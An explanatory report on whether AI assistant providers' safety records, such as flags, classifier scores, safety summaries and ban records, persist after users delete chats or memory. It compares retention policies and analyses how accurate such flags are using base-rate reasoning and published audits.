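# Should records about a user's safety risk survive when the user deletes an AI assistant's memory?

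## What a user deletes and what can remain

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can carry information from one conversation into the next. If a user mentions in March that they don't eat meat, the assistant may suggest vegetarian recipes in June without being reminded. The assistants' makers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, let users view, correct and delete this information. They also keep data about users to catch misuse, enforce their rules and respond when a user seems likely to hurt themselves or someone else. Some of this data stays on the company's servers after the user has deleted the conversation it came from, and some is still used when the user has switched memory off. People disagree about whether companies should keep or use the data in these cases.

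*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the policies and interfaces of five AI assistants. The question matters because users confide symptoms, legal worries and moments of acute distress to these assistants without protection like professional secrecy, and all five providers reserve the right to have human reviewers read conversations.

European law treats nearly all of this as personal data. Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in *CHAPTER I General provisions*, defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, for instance through an online identifier. A risk score attached to an account number qualifies, just as a name does. The controller is the body that decides why and how to use the data, which for a consumer's chats is the company running the assistant.

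### The kinds of stored data

User memory is information that an assistant keeps between conversations to personalise its replies, and that the user can view, change and delete. A typical entry is a note that the user is vegetarian. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company stores saved memories separately from the conversations that produced them, and ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The summary that users see is high-level and may omit details that still shape replies. Anthropic is more selective about what Claude saves. According to its *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude by default saves nothing about a user's health, religion or politics, and it never saves criminal history, even on request.

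The chat history is the list of past conversations that a user can reopen. The provider also keeps conversation logs, which are its own copies of what the user typed and what the assistant replied. A conversation can be in the logs without appearing in the history. For example, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for its API, the service through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. OpenAI says these logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as the outputs of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories).

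Flags and scores derived from a chat are separate records from the chat itself. A flag, set by software or a reviewer, marks a conversation or account that may break the rules or signal danger. A flag on someone who poses no danger is a false positive. A score expresses the same suspicion as a number. For example, a classifier might give a message 0.9 out of 1 for "threat of violence". According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep such scores for years after it has deleted the flagged chats. A reviewer who finds a score after that deletion has no text to check it against.

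OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a written form of derived record that the company has added, called a safety summary. It is a short, temporary note on earlier risk-related conversations that ChatGPT can use in later ones.

Ban records are data, such as a phone number, that a provider keeps to recognise a user whose account it closed for breaking the rules. When someone deletes a ChatGPT account in good standing, OpenAI removes the phone number from its system after a wait, and the person can then sign up with it again. People whose accounts OpenAI disabled for a violation can't reuse their number this way, according to OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account*.

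A safety record is anything a provider keeps about a user because it bears on a risk of serious harm, such as a flag, a score, a summary, a ban record or a retained conversation. A single conversation can appear in the chat history and the logs, lead to an entry in user memory, and trigger a flag. Deleting one of these does not by itself delete the others.

### What each control does

Companies differ in the details, above all in how long they keep what, but their controls work in broadly similar ways.

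If a user tells ChatGPT to forget that they are vegetarian, or deletes that memory in the settings, ChatGPT stops using it to personalise replies. The conversation in which they first mentioned it stays in their chat history. Because ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, OpenAI advises deleting both the memory and the conversation, along with any file or app connection that contains the same fact. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the fact less often but doesn't delete the source. OpenAI may also keep a log of deleted memories for some weeks, for safety and debugging.

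When a user deletes a chat in ChatGPT or the current version of Claude, the chat disappears from the screen at once and the company schedules it for erasure from its systems, but any memory drawn from the chat stays until the user deletes it separately. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists two exceptions to erasure: chats that the company has already de-identified and separated from the account, and chats that it must keep for security or legal reasons. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), a Gemini chat that a human reviewer has read is not erased when the user deletes it, though Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers. The user cannot tell from the screen whether the company has erased a deleted chat or kept it, because the chat is gone from the list either way.

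Turning memory off stops personalisation but does not necessarily delete anything. Claude users can pause memory, which keeps existing memories but stops using them, or reset it, which permanently deletes them. In ChatGPT, past chats remain, and the software may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may still use some context for safety and security in rare cases of high risk, whatever the memory setting. Similarly, Gemini has a setting called Keep Activity that controls whether Google saves chats to the user's activity record. When it is off, Google still uses chats to protect its users and the public, including with help from human reviewers.

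A temporary chat, which Anthropic calls an incognito chat, stays out of the history and creates no memories. In ChatGPT, the user chooses before the first message whether the chat can draw on existing memories, and cannot change this afterwards. Even if the user opts out, ChatGPT may use safety-relevant context from earlier conversations, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Providers also keep a copy of the temporary chat, for 72 hours at Google and up to 30 days at OpenAI. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and memory can draw on it.

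Closing the account deletes the most data. Once the user confirms the request, they permanently lose access and OpenAI deletes their data, apart from a limited set that the law requires or permits it to keep. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives examples of what the company can keep, including data on content or accounts it has banned, material covered by a subpoena, payment records, and a record of the erasure request itself, so that it can show it complied. Even after a ban, Anthropic lets people log in to their Claude account to appeal, export their data or delete the account, though the export may be incomplete, depending on the violation.

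### Storing, using and showing

An exemption is a rule that a user's deletion or memory setting does not apply to the safety record. The word can mean that the provider still stores the record, that the assistant still uses it, or that the provider may still show it to other people. The GDPR's definition of processing, also in *CHAPTER I General provisions*, lists storage, use and disclosure as separate operations, along with restriction and erasure.

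A company can store a record without putting it to everyday use. In 2025, for example, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats even where users had deleted them. The order came in a copyright case and had nothing to do with safety. VentureBeat reported that the company kept the chats in a separate, secure system that only a small number of legal and security staff could open.

OpenAI's safety summaries are short factual notes, written by a model trained for the task, about earlier conversations on subjects such as self-harm. If a later conversation raises a serious concern, ChatGPT can use the note to calm the exchange, refuse harmful details or point the person towards help. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and separately from user memory. An error in a note does more damage than one in a record that is only stored, because it can change the answers a person gets. In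 OpenAI's own evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is a good score but still leaves room for notes that are wrong about someone.

A record can be shown to people inside or outside the company. OpenAI says a limited number of staff and contractors may open user content to investigate abuse, handle legal matters or answer a support request. Its policy for Europe also allows disclosure to government authorities, other companies in the industry and other third parties, for purposes that include protecting the safety of users or the public. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI detects a serious safety concern.

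Users might accept some ways of keeping or using a safety record and reject others. One user might not mind a record in a locked archive but object if the assistant treats her more cautiously because of it. Another might be glad that the assistant takes a past crisis into account but not want the police to read about it.

### Three requests for deletion

Three hypothetical users ask an AI provider to delete everything. The first is a man who described to the assistant an attack he wanted to carry out, and the provider banned him. The second is a novelist who asked for help with murder scenes, and a classifier flagged the chats. The third is a woman who wrote about suicide a year ago and has since recovered.

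The man's ban record may be the only way the provider can recognise him if he comes back. The novelist's flag is a false positive. The woman's flag was correct when the software set it, and whether it is still informative about her depends on how such risks change over a year.

A provider's records may not capture these differences. OpenAI lists "Violence and self-harm" as a single heading among the common violations for which users can lose their accounts, and a record containing only that heading would not show how the three people differ. Ban records can also be wrong. In *Account Deactivated*, on OpenAI's user forum, rvarella complained that appeals were refused without explanation, and someone replied that a known issue had incorrectly deactivated some accounts.

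Supporters of a full exemption would let users delete their user memory, except for anything that bears on serious harm. They argue that a person planning violence has the most to gain from being able to delete records, and that some dangers show only across many conversations.

Opponents of any exemption want the provider to delete all of it, including the man's record. They argue that people have a right to take back what they confided, and that whatever a company keeps can be stolen by hackers or demanded by police.

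A middle position is to exempt only certain kinds of records from deletion, for a limited time, and to restrict who can read them. The provider might keep the man's ban record for a fixed term, delete the novelist's flag once a reviewer has cleared it, and let only a few staff read the woman's record until it expires.

Companies and campaigners seldom hold these views without qualification. *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Mengyi Xu, product counsel at Anthropic, counted the tension between safety and privacy among the "hardest questions" the company faces every day. Anthropic argues that it can detect large patterns of misuse, such as state espionage or data extortion, only when its classifiers can examine many requests together. But it also deletes data automatically after a month, with rare exceptions for flagged material,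 lets only a small set of approved reviewers open conversations, and logs each time one of them does.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, defended the right to delete when it criticized the 2025 court order. It warned that companies can sell or give away retained data, hackers can breach it, and police can obtain it. EFF was writing about every consumer's chats, kept for a copyright dispute. The same risks apply to safety records, but EFF's complaint that the order covered millions of people without good reason has less force against a narrow set of records kept to prevent violence.

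OpenAI has tried to limit who reads the content. It offers some business customers zero data retention, meaning it does not store their prompts and replies after processing them. Safety software compatible with that promise could examine each interaction only by itself. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews automated checks that run across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or, in a variant, on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see an alert's category and severity but none of the text. Whatever the customer's retention terms, OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material.

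## What counts as safety-relevant history

A safety record may contain a trained reviewer's decision that a user broke the rules, or only a score that a classifier gave a chat and that nobody has checked. The two deserve different treatment when the user asks for deletion, so this section sorts safety records by how the provider came to suspect a danger. The four kinds are violations that a person reviewed, automated flags and scores, concerning requests that nobody reviewed, and inferences about a user's vulnerability.

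A provider could cite the same safety record to support quite different claims: that the user typed certain words, that those words broke a rule, or that the user is going to hurt someone. The conversation log shows what the user typed, and a careful reader can usually decide whether it broke a rule. The claim that the user will hurt someone is a prediction, which a closer reading of the chat can improve but not settle.

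### Four kinds of record

A reviewed violation is a breach of the provider's rules that a trained person has confirmed by reading the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how software flags ChatGPT accounts or conversations and trained staff then review them, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The staff decide whether each case breaks the rules, suggests that the user may become violent, needs a more detailed review, or can be dismissed. OpenAI uses human reviewers because software can detect a worrying signal without fully capturing what the user meant.

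A reviewed violation is usually the strongest evidence a provider has, but only of what the user has already done. The danger is mostly to other people, as with threats or weapons. The record can be short, perhaps a category, a date and a decision, but it amounts to an accusation, and a leak could ruin the user's reputation.

Anthropic bans accounts for repeated breaches of its usage policy, but also for being created in a country where Claude is not available. A ban record that omits the reason therefore does not show that the user is dangerous.

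An automated flag or score is much weaker evidence. Its strength depends on how often the software errs and how rare the danger to the user or others is, and a reviewer can't learn either from the record. A label such as "violent threat" next to someone's account can harm them even if it is wrong, though a flag can seem less private than a conversation because it contains little text.

A concerning request that nobody reviewed is a retained conversation that looks alarming but that no person has read, such as a question about poisons that leave no trace. OpenAI says trained staff assess what its software flags, but the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group working through millions of ChatGPT messages cannot keep up. An unread conversation may be better evidence than a score because someone can still read it and see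 the context. It is also the most revealing thing a provider can keep, because it contains whatever else the user mentioned, including facts about relatives or colleagues who never used the assistant. The provider won't know who might be in danger until somebody reads the conversation.

An inference about vulnerability is a conclusion that the user may be suicidal, psychotic or unhealthily attached to the assistant. Such inferences concern a small share of a very large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The danger is mainly to the user, so a provider that keeps the record against the user's wishes is protecting someone from themselves, which is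 harder to justify than protecting other people. The record is also health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other information.

Inferences about vulnerability have a poor track record as predictions. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a systematic review by Belsher and colleagues of 17 machine learning models for predicting death by suicide. For most of the models, at most 1% of the people marked as at risk later died by suicide. Clinicians' scales do somewhat better, but the figure for them can be as low as 5.5%. Even an accurate record that a user wrote about suicide on a certain date may do little to predict what will happen to them.

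A single record can belong to more than one kind. OpenAI's safety summaries cover both self-harm and harm to others, so one might note that a user described a plan to attack a colleague, and another that a user seemed to be in despair.

### Testing the sorting on four users

The man who described an attack has a reviewed violation only after a trained person reads the conversation and confirms it. Until then, his record, like the novelist's, consists of a flag and an unread conversation.

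A reviewer can tell the two users apart because the conversation often shows that the novelist is writing fiction. She may have pasted in earlier chapters, or asked whether the detective should find the body sooner. The man could pretend to be writing a novel, and a reviewer might believe him, but the reviewer still has evidence that the classifier's score alone doesn't provide.

The record of the woman who wrote about suicide a year ago contains an inference about her vulnerability. A reviewer may have confirmed that she wrote what the software detected, and in that sense her record is as reliable as the man's. Filing the two together would still be a mistake, because she threatened nobody and her record describes a state that has passed.

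A security researcher's requests are harder to classify. Suppose companies pay her to look for weaknesses in their networks, and she asks the assistant for code that exploits a known flaw. An attacker would type the same request. Her work is legitimate because she has a contract with the network's owner, but the contract is not in the chat, so a reviewer could read the whole conversation and still wrongly confirm a violation.

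In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a user says that OpenAI closed an account for "Cyber Abuse" after ChatGPT had only summarised and sorted job applicants' employment histories. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify this claim. The post also quotes OpenAI's policy, which forbids activity that "targets live systems without authorization", but a chat log is unlikely to show whether a user had authorisation.

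Human review therefore makes a record much more reliable when the missing context is in the conversation, as with the novelist, but helps less when the context is outside it, as with the researcher. The provider should not treat her violation as confirmed until she has had a chance to explain herself and show the contract. This problem may become more common, because OpenAI says it may explore methods similar to safety summaries for biology and cybersecurity, where professionals and attackers often make the same requests.

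### Why a second flag may add little

Most flagged users will be harmless if the danger is rare enough, even when the flagging software is accurate. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, of whom 100 will commit serious violence. Software flags 80 of those 100. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 10,000 people. Of the roughly 10,080 flagged users, 80 will commit serious violence, or less than 1%.

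The provider might do better by keeping the flags and acting only when a user receives a second one. Suppose the software again flags 80% of the dangerous users, which leaves 64. The number of harmless users flagged twice depends on whether the software's errors are independent. If they are, a harmless user with one flag is no more likely than any other harmless user to get another, so 0.1% of the 10,000, or 10 people, receive a second flag. In that case, 64 of the 74 users with two flags are dangerous.

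But the novelist keeps writing crime fiction, and the software that wrongly flagged her first murder scene will probably flag her next one. If 30% of the wrongly flagged users receive a second flag, 3,000 harmless people remain in the group with the 64 dangerous ones.

| Rule | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 80 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Two flags, errors independent | 64 | 10 | 86% |
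| Two flags, 30% of errors repeat | 64 | 3,000 | 2% |

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives the general formula behind such results, for tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit violence before trial. A tool's likelihood ratio is the rate at which it flags dangerous people divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones. The odds that a flagged person is dangerous equal the odds before the flag multiplied by this ratio. If 1% of people are dangerous, the odds before the flag are 1 to 99, so a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 99 for half of its flags to be right.

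In the invented example, the odds start at about 1:100,000. The software's likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 0.1%, or 800, which raises the odds to 1:125. A second, independent flag multiplies them by 800 again, to more than 6:1. But if 30% of wrongly flagged users are flagged again, the second flag's likelihood ratio is only 80% divided by 30%, or about 2.7. Most users with two flags are harmless if more than 0.64% of wrongly flagged users receive a second flag.

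A likelihood ratio of 800 is generous compared with the ratios of 2 to 6 that Pollanen estimates for the tools courts use. Those tools rely mostly on criminal records, and a chat in which someone describes a plan may well be more informative. Still, no provider can fix the problem by rescaling its scores to look more like probabilities. Pollanen proves that rescaling leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged as long as it keeps people in the same order of risk.

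Pollanen also shows how harmless people can accumulate risk markers. In a worked example, a tool counts ten possible markers, such as past arrests. Two groups commit violence at the same rate, 3%, but the police watch one group more closely, so each marker appears on the records of 35% of its harmless members, compared with 15% in the other group. The tool's flags are right 64% of the time in the less policed group and 11% in the more policed one. Data from Broward County, Florida, fit this pattern. Black defendants there had, on average, 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, but 2.9 times the false positive rate.

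A provider that counts how often an AI assistant's users are flagged could partly be measuring how much they write and on what subjects. A crime writer who uses the assistant for six hours a day gives the software far more chances to flag something by mistake than someone who asks for a recipe once a week.

So history improves accuracy only to the extent that errors do not repeat. The provider learns almost nothing new about the novelist from a second flag on another murder scene. If the man first wrote about hating a colleague and a week later asked when the colleague leaves the office, the later message would add new information. An old record is most useful when it supplies this kind of context, rather than just adding to the number of flags. Likewise, a reviewer's note that the novelist writes crime fiction would prevent more mistakes than a second flag, though the novelist might not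 want the provider to keep that either.

Waiting for a second flag also has a cost. In the example, the provider misses 36 of the 100 dangerous users instead of 20.

### How accurate real flags are

Researchers have published very little about how well consumer assistants detect danger in live conversations. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls research on real-time detection of suicide risk in deployed consumer chatbots "virtually nonexistent". The best available evidence comes from a more specialised product, a mental health support chatbot called Ash. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash in *Beyond Simulations*. Several of these researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

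In the audit, a language model read each conversation four times and looked for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. To measure its errors, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what it had decided. They found such signs in six. The model had flagged all six in at least three of its four readings, but it had also flagged five others, so only 6 of its 11 flags were correct. Its false positive rate was 5 in 594, or about 0.8%, eight times the rate in the invented example. With only six real cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

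People in distress seek Ash out, so the problem would be worse in an assistant that most people use for homework and recipes. If 0.15% of conversations contained such signs, instead of the 1% that the clinicians found, only about 15% of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

The audit also shows that the model can repeat its errors. It had flagged each of the five false positives in at least three readings. In a batch of 10,000 conversations from December 2025, the model flagged 224 by the same rule. Ash's own safety classifier had detected 156 of these, and clinicians read the other 68 and found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 33. The model is more likely to repeat an error when rereading the same text than when reading a new conversation, but if a user returns to the same subject in the same style, the new conversation is close to a rereading.

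Across the 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the safety classifier had missed, although Ash itself gave the user a crisis line or similar help in 77 of them. One user had invented a code of symbols and colours for self-harm, in which black meant "intensely thinking of it". When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages. Software could have interpreted them only by using the earlier conversation that explained the code, so the history added information that a second flag would not.

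Error rates also depend heavily on which harmless messages the researchers choose. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a crisis filter made by their employer, the health technology company Verily. They generated 1,800 messages, half of them describing a crisis, such as suicide, abuse or violence towards others. The filter detected 99.0% of the crisis messages and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the rest. But the harmless messages covered topics such as appointments, insurance and diet, which are hard to mistake for a crisis.

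The researchers then tested the filter on 794 human-written messages from a public dataset on suicide and self-harm, and its false positive rate rose to 14%. The rate for OpenAI's general moderation filter, tested for comparison, rose from 0.1% to 10%. That filter had also missed 58% of the crises in the simulated messages. A company could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 0.1% for software that would flag 10% of messages from people who write about dark subjects for good reasons.

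How much this matters depends on how rare crises are. Nelson and colleagues calculate that if 2% of messages described a crisis, 72% of the Verily filter's flags would be correct at the error rates from the simulated test. At the error rates from the public dataset, about 12% would be correct.

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports that its scam detector wrongly flagged 2.7% of ordinary conversations. It also wrongly flagged five of 76 harmless conversations (6.6%) written to resemble scams, such as a friendly chat that starts with a wrong number. The sample is too small to be sure how large the difference is, but it suggests that harmless conversations are flagged more often when they resemble scams. The novelist and the security researcher are in a similar position, because they are harmless but resemble dangerous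 people.

A model's instructions can also change its errors. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* compares a language model's judgements with those of experts on 100 transcripts from a German crisis helpline for young people. With no examples in its instructions, the model detected 93% of cases of low suicide risk but correctly cleared only 49% of the transcripts without that risk. After the researchers added a few examples, it detected 50% and cleared 92%. Two flags from the same model can therefore mean different things if the company changed the instructions between them. A record that lasts for years should state which version of the software produced it.

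A simple word list can do better than a small language model at finding suicide-related text. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* tests a word list and GPT-4o mini on 171,468 pieces of text that 22 teenagers typed on their phones. Trained raters had marked 0.44% of the entries as related to suicide. The word list and the model each found 86% of these, but the model produced substantially more false positives. Of the entries that the word list flagged, 57% were ones the raters had marked. GPT-4o mini is far behind current models, so the comparison is better evidence of how difficult the task is than of what software can now do.

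There is even less evidence on violent intent. Nelson and colleagues included 100 messages about violence towards others, all simulated, so nobody could check whether the writers later attacked anyone. All the error rates above measure how well software recognises certain content, which is easier than predicting what a person will do.

AI companies could fill some of this gap from their own data, but so far they have mostly published totals. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for judging that number (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), so it is unclear whether most of the referrals were right. There is also some evidence of missed cases. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the system for warning parents did not work as intended.

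Anthropic's appeal figures come closer to an error rate, but they don't show how often bans are wrong. According to its *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The reversals were about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. Many innocent people may not bother to appeal, and someone who opened thousands of fake accounts has little reason to. The totals also combine bans for dangerous conduct with bans for using Claude from an unsupported country.

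*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. To show how reliable OpenAI's flags are, the report would need to include the share of flags that reviewers dismissed, separately for violence and self-harm, and an estimate of missed cases based on a random sample of unflagged conversations.

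## What AI companies keep after deletion

A wrong flag can do harm for as long as the company keeps it. OpenAI and Anthropic both erase ordinary chats from their systems within 30 days after a user deletes them. Companies differ much more over material that their software or staff have singled out. Anthropic may keep a flagged chat for two years and the chat's score for seven. Google may keep a Gemini chat for three years if a human reviewer has read it. OpenAI gives no period for its data on banned accounts, and says only that it keeps safety summaries for "a limited time".

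Microsoft stores conversations with its assistant, Copilot, for 18 months unless the user deletes them sooner. Meta decides case by case how long to keep information, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The clause covers Meta's products and services in general and isn't specific to chats with its assistant, Meta AI.

The table gives the periods as they stood in the second half of 2026.

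| Company | Record | Period | Trigger | Effect of deletion or memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deleted chat | Up to 30 days | User deletes the chat | Deletion starts the period; security and legal exceptions |
| OpenAI | Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Any temporary chat | Same period with or without personalisation |
| OpenAI | Log of a deleted memory | Up to 30 days | User deletes a saved memory | Outlasts the memory |
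| OpenAI | Safety summary | "Limited time" | Earlier signs of self-harm or harm to others | Turning memory off does not stop its use |
| OpenAI | Data on banned content or accounts | No period given | Breach of usage policies | Can outlast deletion |
| Anthropic | Deleted chat | Up to 30 days | User deletes the chat | Deletion starts the period |
| Anthropic | Flagged chat | Up to 2 years | Automated flag | Can outlast deletion |
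| Anthropic | Score of a flagged chat | Up to 7 years | Automated flag | Can outlast deletion |
| Anthropic | Business use of its most capable models | At least 30 days | Any request | Overrides zero data retention, with a temporary exception |
| Google | Temporary chat, or chat with Keep Activity off | 72 hours | Any such chat | The setting shortens storage but does not prevent it |
| Google | Chat read by a human reviewer | Up to 3 years | Review for quality or safety | Outlasts deletion |
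| Google | Data needed for security or abuse prevention | No period given | Google's need for the data | Can outlast deletion |
| Microsoft | Copilot conversation | 18 months by default | Any conversation | User can delete it at any time |
| Meta | Information in general | Case by case | Meta's need for the data | Not specified |

### Ordinary chats

Erasing a deleted chat should take OpenAI at most 30 days. Until then, the chat may remain on a server, but the user can't recover it, even through OpenAI's support staff.

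According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company runs safety classifiers in real time. If a user describes an attack and deletes the chat a minute later, the classifiers may already have flagged it, in which case the longer retention periods apply.

OpenAI uses the same 30-day limit for other records. If a user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT draw on past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from those chats for deletion within 30 days. It can also keep a log of a deleted memory for up to 30 days. But ChatGPT can save files separately from the conversation, so someone who uploaded a diary and deleted only the chat about it might still have the diary in the Library, ChatGPT's file store.

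OpenAI keeps temporary chats for up to ten times as long as Google does, and the companies' explanations don't account for the difference. OpenAI says it keeps them "for safety purposes". Google says it needs them to reply to the user and to protect its users and the public, but the example it gives is a system failure, not a dangerous user.

Both limits have exceptions. OpenAI may keep temporary chats longer than 30 days for safety or legal reasons. A temporary chat can also use a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. If that GPT sends data to another company, that company may keep it for more than 30 days and use it for its own purposes.

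Users can also unintentionally extend how long a company keeps their chats by sending feedback. If someone who has turned Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects it along with up to 24 hours of their chats. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the account. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years. Someone who clicks "thumbs down" on a reply during a crisis could therefore leave a longer-lasting record than if they had closed the window.

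Default retention settings matter more than the 30-day limit for people who never delete anything. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user chooses three months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. ChatGPT keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them or, in a workplace account, until they are removed under the employer's retention policy.

### Flagged and reviewed chats

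Anthropic's longest retention periods apply to chats that its software has flagged as breaking the usage policy. Anthropic may keep the text of these chats for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven, even if no person has confirmed the violation.

Suppose the software wrongly flags one of the novelist's murder scenes in December 2026. Anthropic may keep the scene until December 2028 and the score until December 2033, so for five years it could have a record of suspicion about her without the text that prompted it. The company's retention page doesn't state whether these periods become shorter if a reviewer clears the flag.

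A score reveals much less about someone than a conversation does, which may be why Anthropic allows itself to keep scores longer, for up to seven years. But this means it can keep the weakest evidence the longest. The seven-year limit would be easier to defend if it applied only to scores that a reviewer had confirmed, and if the reviewer had recorded what they found.

Anthropic may keep any chat beyond these limits as necessary to comply with the law, resolve disputes, or combat breaches of its policy. The last exception could cover much of what a safety record is for.

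In 2024, Anthropic said it kept classification scores for seven years for all its products, without limiting this to flagged chats. The current wording covers only flagged chats, so Anthropic should not keep a score for seven years on someone who only asks for recipes. The same two-year and seven-year limits apply to business customers and consumers, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Anthropic normally deletes unflagged API prompts and replies within 30 days.

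It is less clear how long Anthropic keeps the chats of the woman who wrote about suicide. The long retention periods apply to chats flagged as violations, and she didn't obviously break a rule by saying she wants to die. If the software doesn't flag her chats as violations, Anthropic should normally erase them within 30 days of her deleting them.

Google's three-year period begins with human review, which may have nothing to do with danger. Reviewers check whether Gemini's answers were inaccurate, harmful or poor, suggest better ones, and look for breaches of Google's rules. A conversation about cooking could therefore stay on Google's servers for three years after the user deletes it, while a more worrying one that no reviewer opened is erased. So the three-year rule is a poor model for an exemption based on safety.

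Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them. This protects the user, but it also means Google can't use the copies to recognise someone who described an attack if they return. A disconnected chat may still identify a user who mentioned her employer and her town. Google also keeps related data, such as the user's language, device type and location.

Google keeps temporary chats for up to 72 hours and reviewed chats for up to three years. Its reviewers may read temporary chats to protect the public, but Google does not specify which limit then applies. It also keeps some data for longer to prevent fraud and abuse, but does not give a period.

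OpenAI is even vaguer about how long it keeps records of violations. Its Europe privacy policy of 24 August 2026 allows it to keep data on banned content and banned accounts. The sentence that allows this seems to be missing a few words: OpenAI "may retain that data for to protect our services". The policy lists factors that OpenAI considers when deciding how long to keep data, including the data's purpose, its sensitivity and the harm a leak could do. These factors can conflict. A conversation about a planned attack is sensitive, which favours deleting it soon, but it is also useful for recognising a dangerous person, which favours keeping it. A banned user can't tell from the list when OpenAI will erase the data.

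According to DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services, people or automated systems may review Copilot chats that Microsoft's software flags, and users can't opt out. DeleteMe doesn't say how long Microsoft keeps chats after such a review.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI announced its safety summaries on 14 May 2026. They are meant for messages that look harmless unless the reader knows what came before.

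A man might tell ChatGPT that he hates a colleague, then ask a week later, in a new conversation, when the colleague leaves the office. On its own, the second message may look like a routine question about someone's working hours. With a summary of the first conversation, ChatGPT can recognise the danger and decline to help him find the colleague.

Psychiatrists and psychologists, including specialists in suicide prevention and forensic psychology, advised OpenAI on when the software should write a summary, how much of the earlier conversation matters, and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. OpenAI has therefore considered how quickly such information goes out of date, but it hasn't published the period it chose, so the woman who wrote about suicide a year ago can't tell whether a summary about her still exists.

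OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* distinguishes between using a conversation to personalise replies, to train models, and to respond safely in rare cases of high risk. As of November 2026, users could turn off the first two uses but not the third, so turning memory off didn't stop OpenAI from using conversations for safety.

For safety reasons, a company can also train on content from users who have opted out. OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak for people who do sensitive cybersecurity work. During Daybreak sessions on a personal account, OpenAI may train its models on the user's content to strengthen its safeguards against misuse, even if the user has opted out of training. The opt-out still applies outside those sessions.

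OpenAI has been much clearer about memory settings than about deletion. Its instructions for removing remembered information don't mention safety summaries. OpenAI has not said whether deleting a chat also deletes a summary of it, or whether users can see, correct or delete a summary themselves.

#### What the tests found

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response.

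| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI has not published the baselines, so nobody outside the company can tell how safe the model was before or after the changes. If the 52% is a relative improvement, the share of safe responses might have risen from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. If it is an increase of 52 percentage points, the share might have risen from 40% to 92%.

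Still, a relative improvement of 52% in safe responses means that the earlier rate was at most 66%, since the rate cannot exceed 100%. The model had therefore failed at least a third of the tests involving harm to others across conversations. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the model had failed more than half. For self-harm, the relative improvement implies an earlier failure rate of at least 28%. These were deliberately hard cases, so failure rates in everyday use could be much lower.

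ChatGPT's improvement at noticing danger within a single conversation doesn't depend on keeping anything afterwards, so OpenAI could still delete everything when the user asked. Only the improvement across conversations supports keeping a record, and the summaries may not explain all of it. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use context more carefully, and it hasn't published how much each change contributed.

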